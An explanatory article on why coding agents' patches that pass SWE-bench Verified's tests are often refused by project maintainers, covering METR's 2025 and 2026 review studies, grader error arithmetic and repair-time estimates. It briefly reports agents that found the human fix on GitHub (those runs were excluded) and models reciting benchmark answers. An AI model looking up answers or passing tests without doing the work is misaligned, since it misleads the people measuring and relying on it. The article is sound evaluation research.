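# The gap between passing automated tests and producing work that people would accept

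## What is the difference between passing the tests and being accepted?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by itself, running commands and editing files until it submits a result. Researchers mostly measure coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks that a program scores. For software, the scoring program usually runs unit tests, each of which runs one piece of the code and compares its output with the expected result. In real software projects, by contrast, a maintainer, meaning a person with authority over changes to the project, reads the proposed code and decides whether to accept it.

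Maintainers can reject code that passes every test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, had maintainers review the work of models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. In March 2026, it reported that their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate. This gap matters because many claims about how soon AI will do the work of software engineers are based on pass rates. One small bug, which was fixed in a real project and also used as a benchmark task, shows most of what maintainers look at and tests leave out.

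### One bug, from report to merge

Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, checks that usernames contain only letters, digits and a handful of symbols. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the check also accepted names ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Django describes the permitted names with a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text), and the pattern ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches just before a final newline as well as at the end of the text, which is easy to miss. Grosse suggested replacing the `^` and `$` at the two ends of the pattern with `\A` and `\Z`, and called the change trivial.

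A report like this is called an issue, or a ticket in Django. The project accepted the ticket as valid, Ryan Schave took it on, and a pull request followed. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can inspect before it goes in. A reviewer named Tim noticed that its tests did not cover a newline at the *start* of a name, and the ticket went back with the flag "patch needs improvement". The author worked out that `^` and `\A` behave identically here, restored `^` and kept only `\Z`. The project closed the ticket as fixed, and Django's released code has the pattern in that form. The repair took a round of review even though it only replaces one character with two, on two lines of one file.

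Bigger changes can take more rounds. Django's guide for contributors, *Triaging tickets*, gives an example in which the patch (the set of edits) goes back to its author twice. Anyone may review a patch by downloading it, trying it out, running the project's tests with it, and checking that it includes the new tests and documentation it needs. Many projects also use continuous integration, which automatically runs the tests and a formatting checker on every pull request, so that reviewers don't have to read changes that fail them. Reviewers send a patch back for missing tests, for missing documentation, or because it "needs improvement", a flag that covers flaws in the implementation, conflicts with newer code, and code below the project's standards. Once someone other than the author has marked the patch as ready, one of Django's mergers reviews it a final time and decides whether to add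 it to the main code. A ticket can also end as "wontfix", which means that the project does not want the change, even if the code works.

Django's *Submitting patches* states that the code itself is "an essential part of a patch, but it is not the only part". A bug fix should include a regression test, which would catch the bug if it returned, and a change in behaviour should include documentation.

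### The same bug as a benchmark task

In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, the username bug is task django__django-11099. The agent receives the text of Grosse's report and a copy of Django from before the fix. The discussion between author and reviewer is not part of the task. The agent edits the code and submits once. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a program then runs two sets of tests that the agent cannot see. One set comes from the human pull request and contains tests that fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The other set contains tests that pass both before and after the human fix, and these check that the agent hasn't broken other parts of the project. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

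If an agent copied Grosse's suggestion exactly, including `\A`, its patch would accept and reject the same usernames as the merged version, so no test on usernames could tell the two apart. That seems fair, since they do the same thing. But on the ticket, the human patch was sent back because of a gap in its tests. That objection cannot come up in the benchmark, which runs only the hidden tests, so an agent that wrote no tests of its own scores as well as one that wrote twenty.

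| | Review in a project such as Django | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The reported fault | Reviewers read the code, try it and run the tests | Hidden tests, on the inputs that those tests contain |
| Effect on other code | The project's tests, plus what reviewers know about the project | Tests that passed before the fix |
| New tests for the change | Reviewers expect them | No check |
| Documentation | Reviewers expect it where behaviour changes | No check |
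| Style and readability | Reviewers judge them against the project's standards | No check |
| Scope | Reviewers can object to unrelated edits | No check, unless an edit breaks a test |
| Chances to revise | Several | None |
| Who decides | A person with merge rights | A program |

The rows without a check favour the agent, while the row on revision puts it at a disadvantage. METR notes the same disadvantage in its own comparison, where agents had one attempt, whereas human developers mostly get feedback and try again.

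*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from the 12 projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests from each pull request with and without the rest of its code, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. A median of 51 further tests per task check that older behaviour still works, but in 60% of the tasks only one test checks whether the agent has fixed the reported problem.

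OpenAI then suspected that many of these tasks were impossible to solve, and that scores on them therefore understated what models could do. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. It removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem, which was 68.3% of them, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The developers rated whether the issue text gave enough information and whether the tests would reject a valid solution, since either problem could make an agent fail unfairly. They could report the opposite fault, tests so loose that bad code passes, only in a free-text field for other major problems. The screening therefore made the benchmark fairer to agents but did much less to ensure that a pass meant good work.

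Reporting a score on the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that faulty tests had survived the screening and that models could recite some of the human fixes, including the username one.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

An automated grader is any program that scores a submission without a person. If the maintainer's decision is the standard, the grader can be wrong by passing unacceptable work (a false positive) or by failing acceptable work (a false negative).

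An agent would produce a false positive if it repaired the username pattern but also rewrote several unrelated functions in its own style. Every test would pass, but a Django reviewer would very likely send the patch back. OpenAI found a real false negative during its screening. A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, had reported that one function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) in the exact wording that the developers had settled on while reviewing the human fix. The issue text gave no hint of this requirement, so almost any reasonable repair would fail. OpenAI has since explained that tests from pull requests tend to have this defect because people write them to validate one specific change, often after a long exchange with the maintainers, and not as a general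 standard for solving the problem.

In a hypothetical example, an agent submits 100 patches. The grader scores all of them, and then a maintainer reviews all of them.

| | Maintainer accepts | Maintainer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 32 | 28 (false positives) | 60 |
| Grader fails | 2 (false negatives) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The benchmark score would be 60%, and the project would get 34 usable patches. The 26-point gap is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, 28 − 2. This holds for any such table, because the patches that both the grader and the maintainer approve, 32 here, count towards both totals and cancel out. A small gap therefore does not prove that a grader is good. With 28 false positives and 28 false negatives, the pass rate and the acceptance rate would be equal, even though the grader was wrong about 56 of the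 100 patches.

"False positive rate" could mean either of two percentages. In the table, 28 of the 60 passing patches are unacceptable, which is 47%, and those same 28 are 42% of the 66 unacceptable patches. The 47% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a passing patch.

Maintainers are also an imperfect standard. When METR showed its reviewers human fixes that their projects had already merged, the reviewers accepted 68%. A refusal therefore sometimes reflects the particular reviewer, and researchers have to allow for that before attributing refusals to the agent.

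### Why benchmarks use programs as graders

Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were too hard for the models of 2023 but had answers that were easy to verify. Unit tests make verification easy because they already exist, run quickly, and can be reused on every new model without human review. Human review is slower. For its study, METR had to recruit four active maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour to judge 296 patches, which covered only 3 of the 12 projects. The review would have to be repeated for each new model. Tests also give the same result each time unless the setup is faulty, whereas two maintainers may disagree about the same patch.

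Some qualities are hard to test automatically. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, gives the example of documentation, which is free-form prose, so nobody can easily write a test that tells a clear explanation from a muddled one. When METR's staff reviewed agents' work by hand for that study, they checked whether the code did its job and whether the agent had written adequate tests, and they also looked at documentation, formatting and general code quality.

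Automatic scoring may also affect what models learn. Part of their training is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR hypothesises that models will therefore do better on work that a program can check than on work that it can't. If so, more training of this kind could widen the gap, because pass rates would improve faster than the qualities that tests don't measure.

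This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. METR compared automatic and manual verdicts on 18 tasks attempted by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and such a comparison can reveal a gap without showing its cause. METR also gives reasons to doubt the explanation. It saw the agent make incomplete but decent progress on the softer goals, and thought that skill at these might be improving about as fast as skill at the core task, from a lower starting point. If language models turn out to judge documentation and style well, developers can also use their verdicts as a training reward, which would remove much of the imbalance.

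### Time horizons rest on the same kind of scoring

Automated grading is also used to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, a measure that forecasters of AI progress use heavily. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which researchers estimate that the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones. To find the horizon, researchers run the model on tasks of many lengths, record each attempt as a success or a failure, and fit a curve to the results.

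Programs record whether a model succeeded at a task. METR lists HCAST and RE-Bench, two of the task collections behind its horizons, among the benchmarks with automatic scoring. The January 2026 version of the task set has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. Even with perfect timings, a horizon would include any failures that the graders wrongly passed.

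METR's hypothesis about checkable work was partly an attempt to explain a mismatch between two of its own results. It had measured a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in its 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though many of their tasks were about an hour long. By March 2026, METR was asking more directly whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the issues in real open-source projects.

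## How many test-passing changes would maintainers merge?

Maintainers would have merged well under half of the test-passing patches in METR's March 2026 study. For every 100 issues the agents attempted, about 58 patches passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, and maintainers accepted about 23. Adjusting for how strictly the maintainers judged human fixes raises the 23 to about 33. These figures are for first attempts by models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

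### How the reviews worked

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx (a tool that builds documentation) and one of pytest (a tool for writing and running Python tests). Of the benchmark's 500 issues, 95 come from these three projects. The five models pass the tests on those 95 issues about as often as on the full set, so the sample does not look unusually easy or hard for agents. The maintainers earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality.

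METR took finished patches from runs published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead of running agents itself. Four of the five models came from Anthropic, which had led the benchmark for most of its history, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | Share of the 95 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 32% |
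| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 66% |
| Total | 265 | 56% |

The shares are slightly lower than the true pass rates because METR left out about 2% of Epoch's patches as corrupted. METR says its maintainers reviewed 296 patches, which appears to include these 265 plus 31 test-failing patches that maintainers reviewed separately. The main results are based on the 265. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject.

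To imitate ordinary review, METR uploaded each patch to GitHub, where the projects do their real reviewing, in a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the original issue. Reviewers either accepted the patch or requested changes. If they requested changes, they gave a main reason, ranging from poor style to failure to fix the bug. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and how confident they were in their decision.

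The procedure differed from real review in a few ways. Continuous integration would not run on such old versions of the code, so reviewers had no automatic test results or formatting checks. METR told them instead that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. Finally, it removed debugging files that the agents had left behind.

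METR's reviewers did not know who had written each patch, only that some came from humans. This matters because a project's attitude to AI can affect what it merges. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, found that a repository's record of merging an agent's earlier work improved predictions of whether it would merge a new fix more than any group of the fix's own features did. Merge rates from live projects therefore reflect both the quality of the code and the project's trust in its source.

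A maintainer could see the same issue several times, once per model and perhaps once more with the human fix. METR spread the patches over waves so that no wave contained an issue twice, then checked whether reviewers became harsher or more lenient in later waves. Comparing patches for the same issue and controlling for the model, it found that the merge rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave. The standard error, which is the typical error from having only a sample, was 3.7 points, so the rise is indistinguishable from no effect. METR says this analysis covers 329 reviewed, test-passing patches, but the 265 agent patches and 47 human ones add up to 312, and it does not explain the difference.

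### What the golden baseline corrects, and what it assumes

Some rejections depend more on the reviewer than on the patch. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), a study of two large open-source communities, describes a patch to the Qt software toolkit that one reviewer approved and another blocked as too narrow in scope. The reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the patch.

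To measure how strict its reviewers were, METR mixed some golden patches, the human fixes that the projects had merged, into the review queue. It picked 47 at random, about half of the total, and the maintainers accepted 32 of them, or 68%. METR divides each model's merge rate by this golden baseline. If maintainers merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%, which means they accept the model's patches half as often as human fixes. The golden patches all pass the tests, so the automated grader's baseline is 100% and its scores need no adjustment.

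The division gives the true share of mergeable patches only if three conditions hold. Every golden patch must have been fit to merge, so that all 15 refusals were noise. An agent's good patch must have the same 32% chance of being refused as a human's good patch. Reviewers must also never accept a patch that they should have refused.

METR has evidence that many of the refusals were noise. Reviewers rated the average golden patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, and rated around 85% of golden patches at 80% or higher. METR concludes that the last step is somewhat subjective. But the remaining 15% or so, roughly seven patches, scored below 80%, and some of those may have had real defects. Projects do merge faulty work. *DoGBench* (2026), a documentation benchmark, lists four merged human patches that fail a top-priority criterion because of a concrete defect.

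If the maintainers were right about every golden patch they rejected, there is no noise to correct for, and the raw merge rate is the better estimate. Dividing by 68% would then overstate the share of agent patches that were good. It would also overstate that share if reviewers sometimes accepted bad patches. For example, if reviewers accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, a merge rate of 34% implies that 41% of the patches were good, because 0.68 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 is about 0.34. Dividing by 68% would give 50%.

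The 68% baseline may also be too low. The 47 golden patches come from a random half of all the issues, including hard ones that the agents failed. Maintainers reviewed agents' patches only where the tests had passed, and those issues were probably easier on average. If maintainers accept human fixes to easy issues more readily, the right baseline for the agents' patches is higher.

Other conditions would make the agents' adjusted merge rate too low. A maintainer might remember a golden patch, which is already in the project's code, and approve it for that reason. That would raise the baseline above what an unfamiliar patch of the same quality would get. METR also does not rule out that reviewers recognised AI-written code, which often has typical mistakes and habits of style. If they marked patches down for this, the agents' merge rate would fall, and a baseline of only human patches can't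 correct for that. The study did not measure any of these effects, so it is unclear whether the adjusted rate is too high or too low overall.

METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the small number of golden patches. Maintainers accepted 32 of 47, and a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%. With the agents' raw merge rate held fixed, that range alone would move METR's adjusted gap of 24 points to between about 16 and 29 points. There is still a gap throughout that range, but its size depends heavily on a few decisions about human patches.

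### The size of the gap

Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, METR found a gap of 34.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. Together, the two numbers determine the average rates behind them. Write P for the share of attempted issues on which the patch passes the tests and M for the share on which maintainers would merge it:

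P − M = 34.9

P − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M / 0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7% and P is about 57.6%. The value of P is consistent with the number of patches reviewed, which was 56% of the possible total before allowing for the corrupted ones.

| Out of 100 issues attempted | Raw | Adjusted by the golden baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 58 | 58 |
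| Patches that maintainers would merge | 23 | 33 |
| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Merged patches as a share of test-passing patches | 39% | 58% |
| Refused patches as a share of test-passing patches | 61% | 42% |

Descriptions of this result can sound contradictory because they measure different things. "24 points lower" refers to all the issues an agent attempted, including those on which it failed the tests, while "half would not be merged" refers only to patches that passed. METR also writes that merge rates are "roughly one-third to one-half" of pass rates. This is the ratio between the two raw rates, and it varies by model. On average it is 23 to 58, or about 40%.

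Press reports also used different figures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* took the "half" from METR's summary. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of test-passing patches, depending on the model. That range is the raw acceptance rate subtracted from 100%, not adjusted for the 32% of human patches that the same maintainers rejected.

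METR's "roughly half" is a loose summary. METR says the phrase holds even after adjusting for noise, but by the arithmetic above, the share of refusals is about three in five before the adjustment and nearer to two in five after it. Half is a fair round number for the whole range but a little high for the adjusted figure alone.

The choice of unit also matters when comparing models. Suppose maintainers refused 42% of every model's test-passing patches, after adjustment. A model that passed the tests on 32% of issues, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, would have a gap of 13 percentage points, while one that passed on 66%, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, would have a gap of 28. The gap in points would double even though maintainers refused the same share of test-passing patches. METR found weak evidence that the gap in points widened over time, and higher pass rates alone would explain part of any widening.

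The acceptance rates before the division are the most direct evidence that the agents' patches were worse than the human ones. All 47 human-written golden patches and all 265 agent patches passed the tests, but maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches and about 39% of the agent patches. The lower end of the interval for the golden patches, 54%, is still well above the agents' rate. METR warns against treating this as a comparison of AI and human developers, because they worked under different conditions.

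Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that the refusals over code quality were most likely due to the maintainers' subjectivity, because good style is a matter of opinion. That may well explain why human patches also did poorly. It can't by itself explain why the agents' patches did so much worse, unless the maintainers happen to dislike the way AI writes code. That is possible, and blinding would not entirely prevent it.

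### Does the result depend on METR's choices?

To check whether maintainers were rejecting nearly finished work over minor issues, METR replaced the merge decision with a looser criterion, counting a patch as a success if the reviewer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of golden patches reach that level, so the bar is fairly low. The raw gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0.

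About 11 of the 35 points were therefore near misses, patches that the reviewer refused but considered almost done. That is roughly a third of the agents' refused patches. About half of the refused golden patches were near misses (17 points out of 32), although this comparison rests on only 15 human patches. Pickiness over final details explains part of the gap, but most of the agents' refused patches had more wrong with them. METR says the looser test gives scores "roughly half" the automated ones. Its raw numbers give a somewhat higher ratio of 34 successes for every 58 passes, or about three-fifths.

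The gap appeared in all three projects but varied a lot in size:

| Project | Maintainers reviewing | Adjusted gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The pytest gap is more than twice the scikit-learn gap. Because only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, there is no way to tell whether the project has unusually high standards, the agents handled its code badly, or that maintainer is just hard to please. METR divided the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, so the study doesn't measure how often two people reach the same verdict on the same patch there either.

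This spread is a reason to treat the standard error of 2.7 points with care. METR computed it by resampling patches, so it measures how much the result would vary with different patches and the same four reviewers. The result could change much more with different maintainers or projects. On this evidence, a gap of 10 or 40 points in another project wouldn't be very surprising.

The gap also depends on METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. Valid patches that fail the tests narrow the gap, so assuming there are none makes it as large as it can be. METR defends the assumption partly by noting that human screeners had removed unfair tests from SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later found that some faulty tests remained. The main evidence for the assumption is therefore the 31 test-failing patches that maintainers reviewed. They covered 27 issues, and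 the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7%).

METR recalculated the results with that rate and found them similar. Agents failed the tests on about 42 of every 100 issues, and 3.7% of 42 is between one and two extra patches, which would narrow the adjusted gap by only about 2 points. One case out of 27 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, though, and the 31 patches came from the pilot and a later check, not a random sample. A 95% interval for one in 27 reaches up to 19%, which is close to a worst case. At that rate, maintainers would accept about 8 more patches per 100 issues, and the adjusted gap would fall to about 12 points, which is still substantial.

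### What the study can't tell us

Several features of the study limit how well its numbers apply to agents used in real projects. Some probably made the gap look larger than it would be in practice, and others smaller.

| Feature of the study | Probable effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Agents had one attempt and no feedback | Larger, because a reviewer's comments might have led to an acceptable patch |
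| Nobody prompted the agents to meet the projects' standards | Larger, according to METR's own expectation |
| Reviewers ignored missing tests | Smaller, because real projects often insist on them |
| METR removed leftover debugging files | Smaller, because a real reviewer would see them |
| No continuous integration | Unclear: formatting tools might have helped the agents, but reviewers may also have missed breakages |
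| Reviewers could guess who wrote a patch | Larger, if they held AI authorship against it |
| One harness ran all the models | Unclear: METR guesses that it affected both scores about equally |

The gap may depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent. METR notes that Epoch AI's runs tend to score below what the model developers report, possibly because Epoch had done less to tune its setup. Epoch's results page for *SWE-bench Verified* records a significant upgrade in February 2026, after the runs that METR used, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A better harness would probably raise pass rates and merge rates together, but nobody knows whether it would raise them equally. If it mostly turned failed tests into passed ones without otherwise improving the code, the gap would grow.

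The tasks were also small, with golden patches that changed about 17 lines of code on average. In METR's smaller study of August 2025, where its own staff judged the work, the average was more than 500 lines. METR therefore warns against comparing the two studies strictly. The 24-point gap was measured on short repairs to mature Python libraries, and it could be larger or smaller for new features or whole programs.

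The issues are also old, and the reviewers knew how their projects had developed since, so they may have objected to patches for reasons that nobody would have raised when the issues were new. They judged the golden patches with the same hindsight, so the baseline should correct for part of this, unless hindsight counts more heavily against one group than the other. METR points out that maintainers may also judge code differently once agents write and review more of it.

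METR does not claim that the agents could not write mergeable code, or that it compared AI and human developers on equal terms. It thinks better prompting could probably remove many of the problems with quality and project standards. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, and objects only to reading a score as the share of real issues that an agent can resolve. METR's earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, is "slightly less surprising" given this gap. The best models of that time passed the tests on 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues, and far fewer of their patches would have been mergeable.

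Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, drew a modest conclusion from it. According to The Decoder, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so progress would soon close even a gap of two to ten times. That holds if the gap stays fixed while capabilities grow. It holds less well if each generation of models improves faster at passing tests than at meeting maintainers' other standards, and this study is too small to show which is happening.

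### Later evidence on models of 2026

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was already out of date when METR published. The Decoder observed that enthusiasm for AI coding in the preceding months had centred on newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. METR does not seem to have repeated the study on any of them. Its *Notes*, a list of shorter research updates, has entries up to 16 November 2026 but none on a second round of blind maintainer review.

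The closest related evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers built its tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. Cognition reports that even the most capable models struggle to meet that standard, which suggests that the gap persists with the models of 2026. The benchmark doesn't show how large the gap is, because an automated process applies criteria that the maintainers set in advance, and no maintainer reviews the finished patches without knowing their origin. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, a submission gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker, so a low score can't be read as the share of patches that a maintainer would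 refuse.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) is closer to METR's question in one respect, because it uses separate tests for requirements taken from comments in which maintainers had asked for changes. It found that many repairs that pass the ordinary tests break those requirements. For example, a patch to Pydantic, a Python library that checks data, can add the requested behaviour and still fail on compatibility. This is evidence that maintainers' objections are at least sometimes specific and checkable. The results don't give a merge rate either, because a maintainer might accept a patch that violates a requirement or reject one that meets them all.

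*SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of 353 tasks in which agents repair security vulnerabilities, reports a much smaller gap. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, an expert judged only 8 to be incomplete. But the expert looked only at patches on which two automated ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so the rest may include more incomplete patches, and 8% is better read as a minimum. The expert also judged only whether the patch fully closed the security hole, which is a narrower question than the one METR's maintainers answered. A patch could pass that check and still be too messy to merge.

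Individual maintainers report different experiences with AI contributions. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes went from being plainly wrong, or covering up symptoms, to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". Andrew Lamb, who works on the database engine Apache DataFusion, wrote in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (December 2026) that he still saw a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has.

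The two accounts are compatible, since a patch can be roughly right and still need changes. Unlike METR's measurement, both describe whatever people chose to submit, from careful work checked by a developer to output no one has read. Lamb's project had 500 open pull requests by mid-October, up from about 300 in the summer, and one account opened 12 of them in under three hours. He concluded that most of the new ones almost certainly came from short prompts with little human review, and the project changed how it handles them. A merge rate from such a queue would depend on how good the models were, how many careless submissions arrived that month, and how much time the maintainers had to read them.

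## What do reviewers object to, and how much work is left?

Maintainers often close a pull request without giving a reason, so a queue like Lamb's shows little about why they turn work down. METR asked for reasons in both of its studies. In the older and smaller one, from August 2025, its staff checked each patch for five kinds of fault and estimated how long a person would need to repair it. Of the four patches that passed the tests, three did what they were meant to do, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation and formatting. METR estimated that repairing them would take about a third of the time needed to write the changes from scratch. Reviewing the patches could take up much of the time saved.

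### Eighteen issues from a trial with developers

The issues came from METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well and took 19% longer when they could use AI. For the follow-up, METR chose 15 issues from stdlib-js, a library of JavaScript functions with 8 million lines of code, and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates test inputs. METR used only issues whose human fix came with unit tests, and favoured shorter ones. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours.

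The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with basic tools for running commands and editing files. It received the issue text, a ready-made copy of the project and internet access, and had to submit a pull request. METR excluded the several runs in which the agent found the human fix on GitHub.

Of the remaining runs, 38% (95% interval ±19 points) passed the tests from the human fix. METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, skipping three issues for lack of time. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was mergeable as it stood.

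METR reports how common each fault was as percentages, and the counts below follow from the sizes of the groups.

| Fault | Runs that passed the tests (4) | Runs that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 (25%) | 11 (100%) |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 4 (100%) | 10 (91%) |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 (75%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Problems with formatting, linting or types | 3 (75%) | 8 (73%) |
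| Other problems of code quality | 2 (50%) | 7 (64%) |

Linting means automatic checks for suspicious or badly formatted code. The documentation row leaves out two issues that needed no documentation.

These groups are so small that one different verdict would move a figure in the "passed" column by 25 points, so the differences between the columns aren't meaningful except in the first row, where METR expected the tests to separate good from bad. Even the finding that none of the four was mergeable is weak evidence by itself, because a standard 95% interval for zero out of four runs from 0 to about 60%. If maintainers would merge 39% of test-passing patches, as the unadjusted results of March 2026 suggest, they would still reject four in a row about one time in seven, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

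In this small sample, the faults came in groups. All 15 patches had at least three of the five, nine had at least four, and three had all five. The four patches that passed the tests had 13 faults between them, so three must have had three faults each and one must have had four. Only one of those 13 faults concerned what the code was supposed to do.

For the August result, METR's staff marked patches down for missing tests, whereas METR told the maintainers in March to ignore them. Even if the staff had ignored missing tests, each of the four patches would still have had at least two faults.

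The agent's instructions explain some of the faults. They told it to test its work and include any scripts it had used for testing, but did not mention the function's documentation or the project's own test suite. METR thinks that project-specific instructions with good examples might have helped narrow the gap. The instructions are a weaker explanation for the formatting problems, which three of the four test-passing patches had even though the agent was told to run any linting steps the project had.

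METR's staff did not maintain these projects, and they knew an agent had written the code. Their standards came from two large, mature projects with hundreds of contributors. METR says many software projects demand less documentation and testing, and that agents may do better on those projects.

### A function that works but is not ready to merge

One issue asked for a function, `sliceGraphemeClusters( str, start, end )`, that extracts part of a text by counting grapheme clusters, which are characters as a reader sees them. JavaScript's built-in `slice` counts the units in which the computer stores the text, which often gives a different result. For example, the emoji of a family of four looks like one character but consists of four person emojis and three invisible joining characters, which take up 11 units in total. Cutting after the first unit would break it apart.

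The human fix came with 26 tests in 10 groups. Some check simple things, such as whether the function takes three arguments and returns an empty text when given one. Others check how it cuts English, Hindi and Chinese text and emoji, including the family and hands in different skin tones. For example, given a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, the function must return the pizza when asked for the piece from position 1 to position 2. The rest check a start position after the end position, a start or end position beyond the text, and negative positions, which count backwards from the end of the text.

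The agent's function goes through the text once and lists the boundaries between clusters. It adds one to the number of boundaries to get the number of clusters, converts any negative positions, and then cuts the text between two of the boundaries. For "hello", the boundaries are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so there are five clusters. The piece from 0 to 3 ends at the third boundary and is "hel".

The human version instead counts the clusters with `numGraphemeClusters`, a function already in the project, and then goes through the text copying the clusters it needs. METR judged the two versions functionally identical and treated the pass as strong evidence of correctness because the tests were so thorough. The two do differ when the input is a number instead of text, because only the agent's version checks for this and stops with an error message. Nobody asked for that check, and METR calls it redundant.

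METR still marked the patch as faulty in the four other categories. Major parts lacked adequate tests, the documentation was missing or below the project's standard, and there were formatting problems. The code was also longer than necessary, partly because the agent had written its own way of counting clusters instead of reusing the existing one. One of its checks can never have any effect because it returns an empty text only if there are zero clusters, and the agent has already added one to the count.

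Because of these problems, the next person to edit the function would have to read more code, work out why a useless check was there, and make changes without tests that would catch a mistake. They would not affect someone who only called the function. METR's staff estimated that repairing the patch would take 15 minutes.

### How long repairs would take

METR made an estimate like this for each of the 15 patches. The estimates averaged 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The other figures in this table follow from those two averages and the 1.3 hours (78 minutes) that maintainers had needed on average.

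| Patches | Average repair | Time left over from 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests (4) | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Failed the tests (11) | About 48 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| All reviewed (15) | 42 minutes | 36 minutes |

METR describes the estimates as very rough and subjective. Its staff made them by comparing each patch with the human fix, without involving the people who wrote the human fixes. The 78 minutes is also METR's average for all 18 issues. If the agent tended to solve the shorter ones, those four would have averaged less than 78 minutes for a person, and the repairs would amount to more than a third of the work.

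Test results are also a poor guide to how much work remains. An agent's patch to make Hypothesis support type aliases, which are second names for existing types, failed two tests because it ignored any custom data generator that a user had set up for an alias. METR estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fix. A stdlib-js patch for the function `forEach` needed 30 minutes of work, even though METR judged its core functionality correct, because its tests, documentation and formatting were all inadequate.

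A patch that a maintainer would refuse can still save time for someone willing to finish it. The hard part of a change is often finding where the code should go and making it work. The agent may have done that already, and what remains may be routine. If the estimates are right, a developer who starts from a test-passing patch can spend up to 52 minutes instructing the agent, waiting for it, and reading and checking its code without losing time overall.

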